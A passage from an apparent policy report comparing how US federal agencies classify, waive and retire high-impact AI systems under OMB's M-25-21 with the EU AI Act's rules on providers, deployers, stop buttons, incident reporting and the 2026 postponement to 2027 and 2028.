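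The rarity of waivers offers only limited reassurance, because agencies have easier ways to avoid the requirements. A waiver needs a risk assessment, a report to OMB and a new certification every year, whereas reclassifying a system requires an official to explain once in writing why it is not high-impact. An agency that cannot manage without a system therefore has a reason to argue that the system is not high-impact instead of admitting its dependence in a waiver.

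### Later changes and disputes

Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, posted its update in mid-July, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), it had mostly filled in the missing sections. It had also changed the status of several systems:

- Customs and Border Protection decided that an identity tool for travellers was no longer high-impact. It gave no reason and deleted the information it had previously published about safeguards.
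- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to a pilot, although the department had said it became operational in September 2025. It deleted the safeguard entries for this tool too, all of which had read "in-progress".
- The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards, but it stated that an appeal process was not applicable.
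- ICE retired two high-impact systems. One had screened résumés since January. The other, called Hurricane Score, had rated how likely immigrants were to abscond while officials processed their cases.

The licence-plate tool shows how the pilot exemption could become a loophole. OMB wrote the exemption for a "proposed" use of AI, which hardly describes a tool that has been operational for ten months. ICE may have cut the tool back to a real trial, but it did not explain the change, so outsiders cannot tell. FedScoop does not report that OMB ordered Homeland Security to stop anything during the three months when the safeguard information was missing.

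In August the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, made it easier for agencies to avoid the high-impact category. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasoned that the AI's output is not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the output.

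OPM argued that some agencies were being too cautious, and that AI combined with human judgement leads to better outcomes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions. But he pointed out that a tool that summarises candidates and recommends what to do can strongly influence who gets the job without any of the required safeguards. New York City's narrow interpretation of its hiring law has a similar effect.

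OPM's exemption depends on an official having time to review the output properly. In October, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported an Agriculture Department IT official's view that staff cuts had made human involvement unsustainable. Agencies that classify systems on the assumption that staff check them should classify those systems again if they lose the staff. Losing staff also weakens the fallback.

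The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses in its inventory. Its inspector general disagreed in September, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inventory omitted a pilot with the software company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general had the better case, because fraud detection is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes. The agency agreed to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

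That dispute became known because an inspector general who was independent of the project examined the agency. M-25-21 would probably work better if someone equally independent had to approve every decision to remove a system from the high-impact category.

### The AI Act before a system is in use

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop an AI system or have it developed, and deployers, which use it. Its strictest rules apply to two kinds of high-risk system. The first kind, listed in an annex, includes many systems used in hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. The second is AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or part of one. Like M-25-21, the Act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules written by people.

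A provider can decide that a system in the listed areas is not high-risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human decision. This exception does not cover systems that profile individuals. The provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and a regulator can challenge the decision. Outsiders can therefore see more than in the United States, where Customs and Border Protection removed a system from the high-impact category without publishing a reason.

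| Stage | Who acts | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Provider | Usually none before launch |
| Conformity assessment | Provider, for most of the listed systems | Independent body for some biometric systems and many products |
| Rights assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | Regulator receives the results |
| Human oversight | Provider designs the controls and deployer assigns the staff | None routinely |
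| Monitoring | Provider and deployer | Regulator can ask for records |
| Incident report | Provider | Regulator receives the report |
| Withdrawal | Provider, or regulator if the provider does not act | Regulator can order it |

The provider starts by identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reducing them, and testing the system against measures and thresholds it set beforehand. It must keep this risk management process up to date for as long as the system is in use.

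Before selling the system, the provider needs a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the legal requirements. Most of the listed systems do not need an outside assessor. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, confirms that only the biometric ones can currently involve an independent assessment body. A company that sells hiring software can therefore assess its own product, declare that it complies and put it on the market. New York City requires an independent auditor for such a tool, but that auditor checks little more than selection rates. The AI Act also covers accuracy, data quality, records and human oversight.

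*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, 2023) argues that an audit's value depends partly on the auditor's independence from the organisation under review. A provider checking its own system lacks that independence. If Amsterdam had built its welfare model under the AI Act, the city would probably have been both provider and deployer, and could have approved its own work.

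Some deployers must then assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. These are mainly public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what they will do if harm occurs. An ordinary private employer does not have to do this for a hiring tool. The 2026 amendment lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment, which saves work but could encourage them to copy a document written for another purpose.

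### Stopping a system under the AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that a person can override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The deployer must assign competent staff with the authority to use these controls. The stop button is similar to the kill switch that EU trading firms must have.

The AI Act does not specifically require a fallback. Banks and other financial firms in the EU do have to prepare for the loss of an AI system under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which, as Shelby points out, has required them to test their technology and manage their dependence on suppliers since January 2025. That law does not cover benefits agencies or most employers. These organizations could write a fallback into their rights assessments as a response to a risk, but the AI Act lets them choose another measure.

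While the system is in use, the provider must collect and analyse information about how it performs. The Commission was originally going to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. The 2026 amendment replaces this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027, so that providers can adapt their plans to their own products. This may make it harder for regulators to compare plans.

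Deployers must also monitor the system. A deployer that has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider and the regulator and suspend use. As written, the duty allows little delay in deciding, but a deployer that depends on the system could still spend months disputing whether it has enough reason to suspect a risk.

Providers must report serious incidents to the regulator, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for some of the most widespread or disruptive incidents. A breach of laws that protect fundamental rights can count as a serious incident, but the deadlines do not shorten the time it takes to notice discrimination because they run only from when the provider learns of it.

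When a system breaks the rules, the national regulator can order the provider to correct or withdraw it, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the provider does nothing, the regulator can ban or withdraw the system. Canada's peer reviewers and New York City's auditors have no such power.

The regulator has to investigate first, and this may take much longer than 15 days. For some systems, including those built on a general-purpose model from the same company, the 2026 amendment makes the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of the provider. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the office can take up to four months to say whether it will. A system that made 50 harmful decisions a week would make more than 800 in four months.

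The AI Act's nearest equivalent to an American waiver is much narrower. A regulator can temporarily allow a system that has not completed its conformity assessment, but only for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. Disruption to an organisation's work is not one of the listed reasons, and the organisation that wants to keep the system does not normally make the decision.

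### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

Almost none of these high-risk rules applies yet. The EU adopted an amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for the listed systems were due to apply. The amendment delayed those rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It also delayed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The duty to report incidents is in another part of the AI Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has no practical effect until those classification rules apply.

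The main argument for the delay was that companies did not yet know exactly how to comply. They were meant to learn this from technical standards, and a company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The EU also concluded that the lack of standards and national authorities would have raised costs too much to keep the original date.

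A provider that designs its own tests before a standard appears may have to repeat them, and rules without a regulator give people little protection. These are good reasons for some delay, but many of the basic duties don't depend on a standard. A public body could already describe whom a system might harm and name the person who can stop it.

The delay also has permanent effects. A provider that puts a system on the market before the new date can keep selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Providers therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027. They may also hesitate to repair a serious fault, because a redesign like the one Epic made to its sepsis model could bring the system under the full rules. The AI Act as passed in 2024 required systems intended for public authorities to comply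 by August 2030, even without a redesign, but it set no such date for unchanged systems used by private employers.

The delay also gives deployers more time to become dependent on systems that nobody was required to assess. By December 2027, an employer may have reorganised its recruitment around a tool it bought in 2026.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to the delay for a different reason. She considers the requirements for high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", and thinks the EU gained time without fixing the rules. Her criticism will look stronger if providers face the same uncertainty in late 2027. By October 2026, the standards organisations had published one of the standards, on how providers manage quality, and were still developing the rest.

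### People harmed before the stop

Neither the American nor the European rules generally require an organisation that stops a system to look for the people it has already harmed.

M-25-21 gives people a way to appeal individual decisions, and agencies are supposed to keep the process from being burdensome. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public. If an untested system wrongly flags someone for fraud, that person cannot sue just because the agency broke OMB's rules, although other laws may help. ICE began using Hurricane Score in February 2019 and retired it about seven years later. M-25-21 did not require ICE to tell the people it had scored or to review decisions based on their scores.

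The AI Act will require deployers of the listed systems to tell people when AI makes or helps make a decision about them. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect can generally ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision. Anyone can complain to the regulator about a breach, but the regulator's job is to make the system comply or remove it. A successful complaint does not automatically reverse a refusal or lead to compensation. People have to seek those remedies under other laws, such as data protection and discrimination law.

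The AI Act deals with a system's past results in one narrow case. In some emergencies, police can start using a high-risk system before a regulator has authorised it. If the regulator then refuses, the police must stop at once and discard all the outputs. This keeps the outputs out of later decisions, but it could also destroy the records that people need to show how the system affected them.
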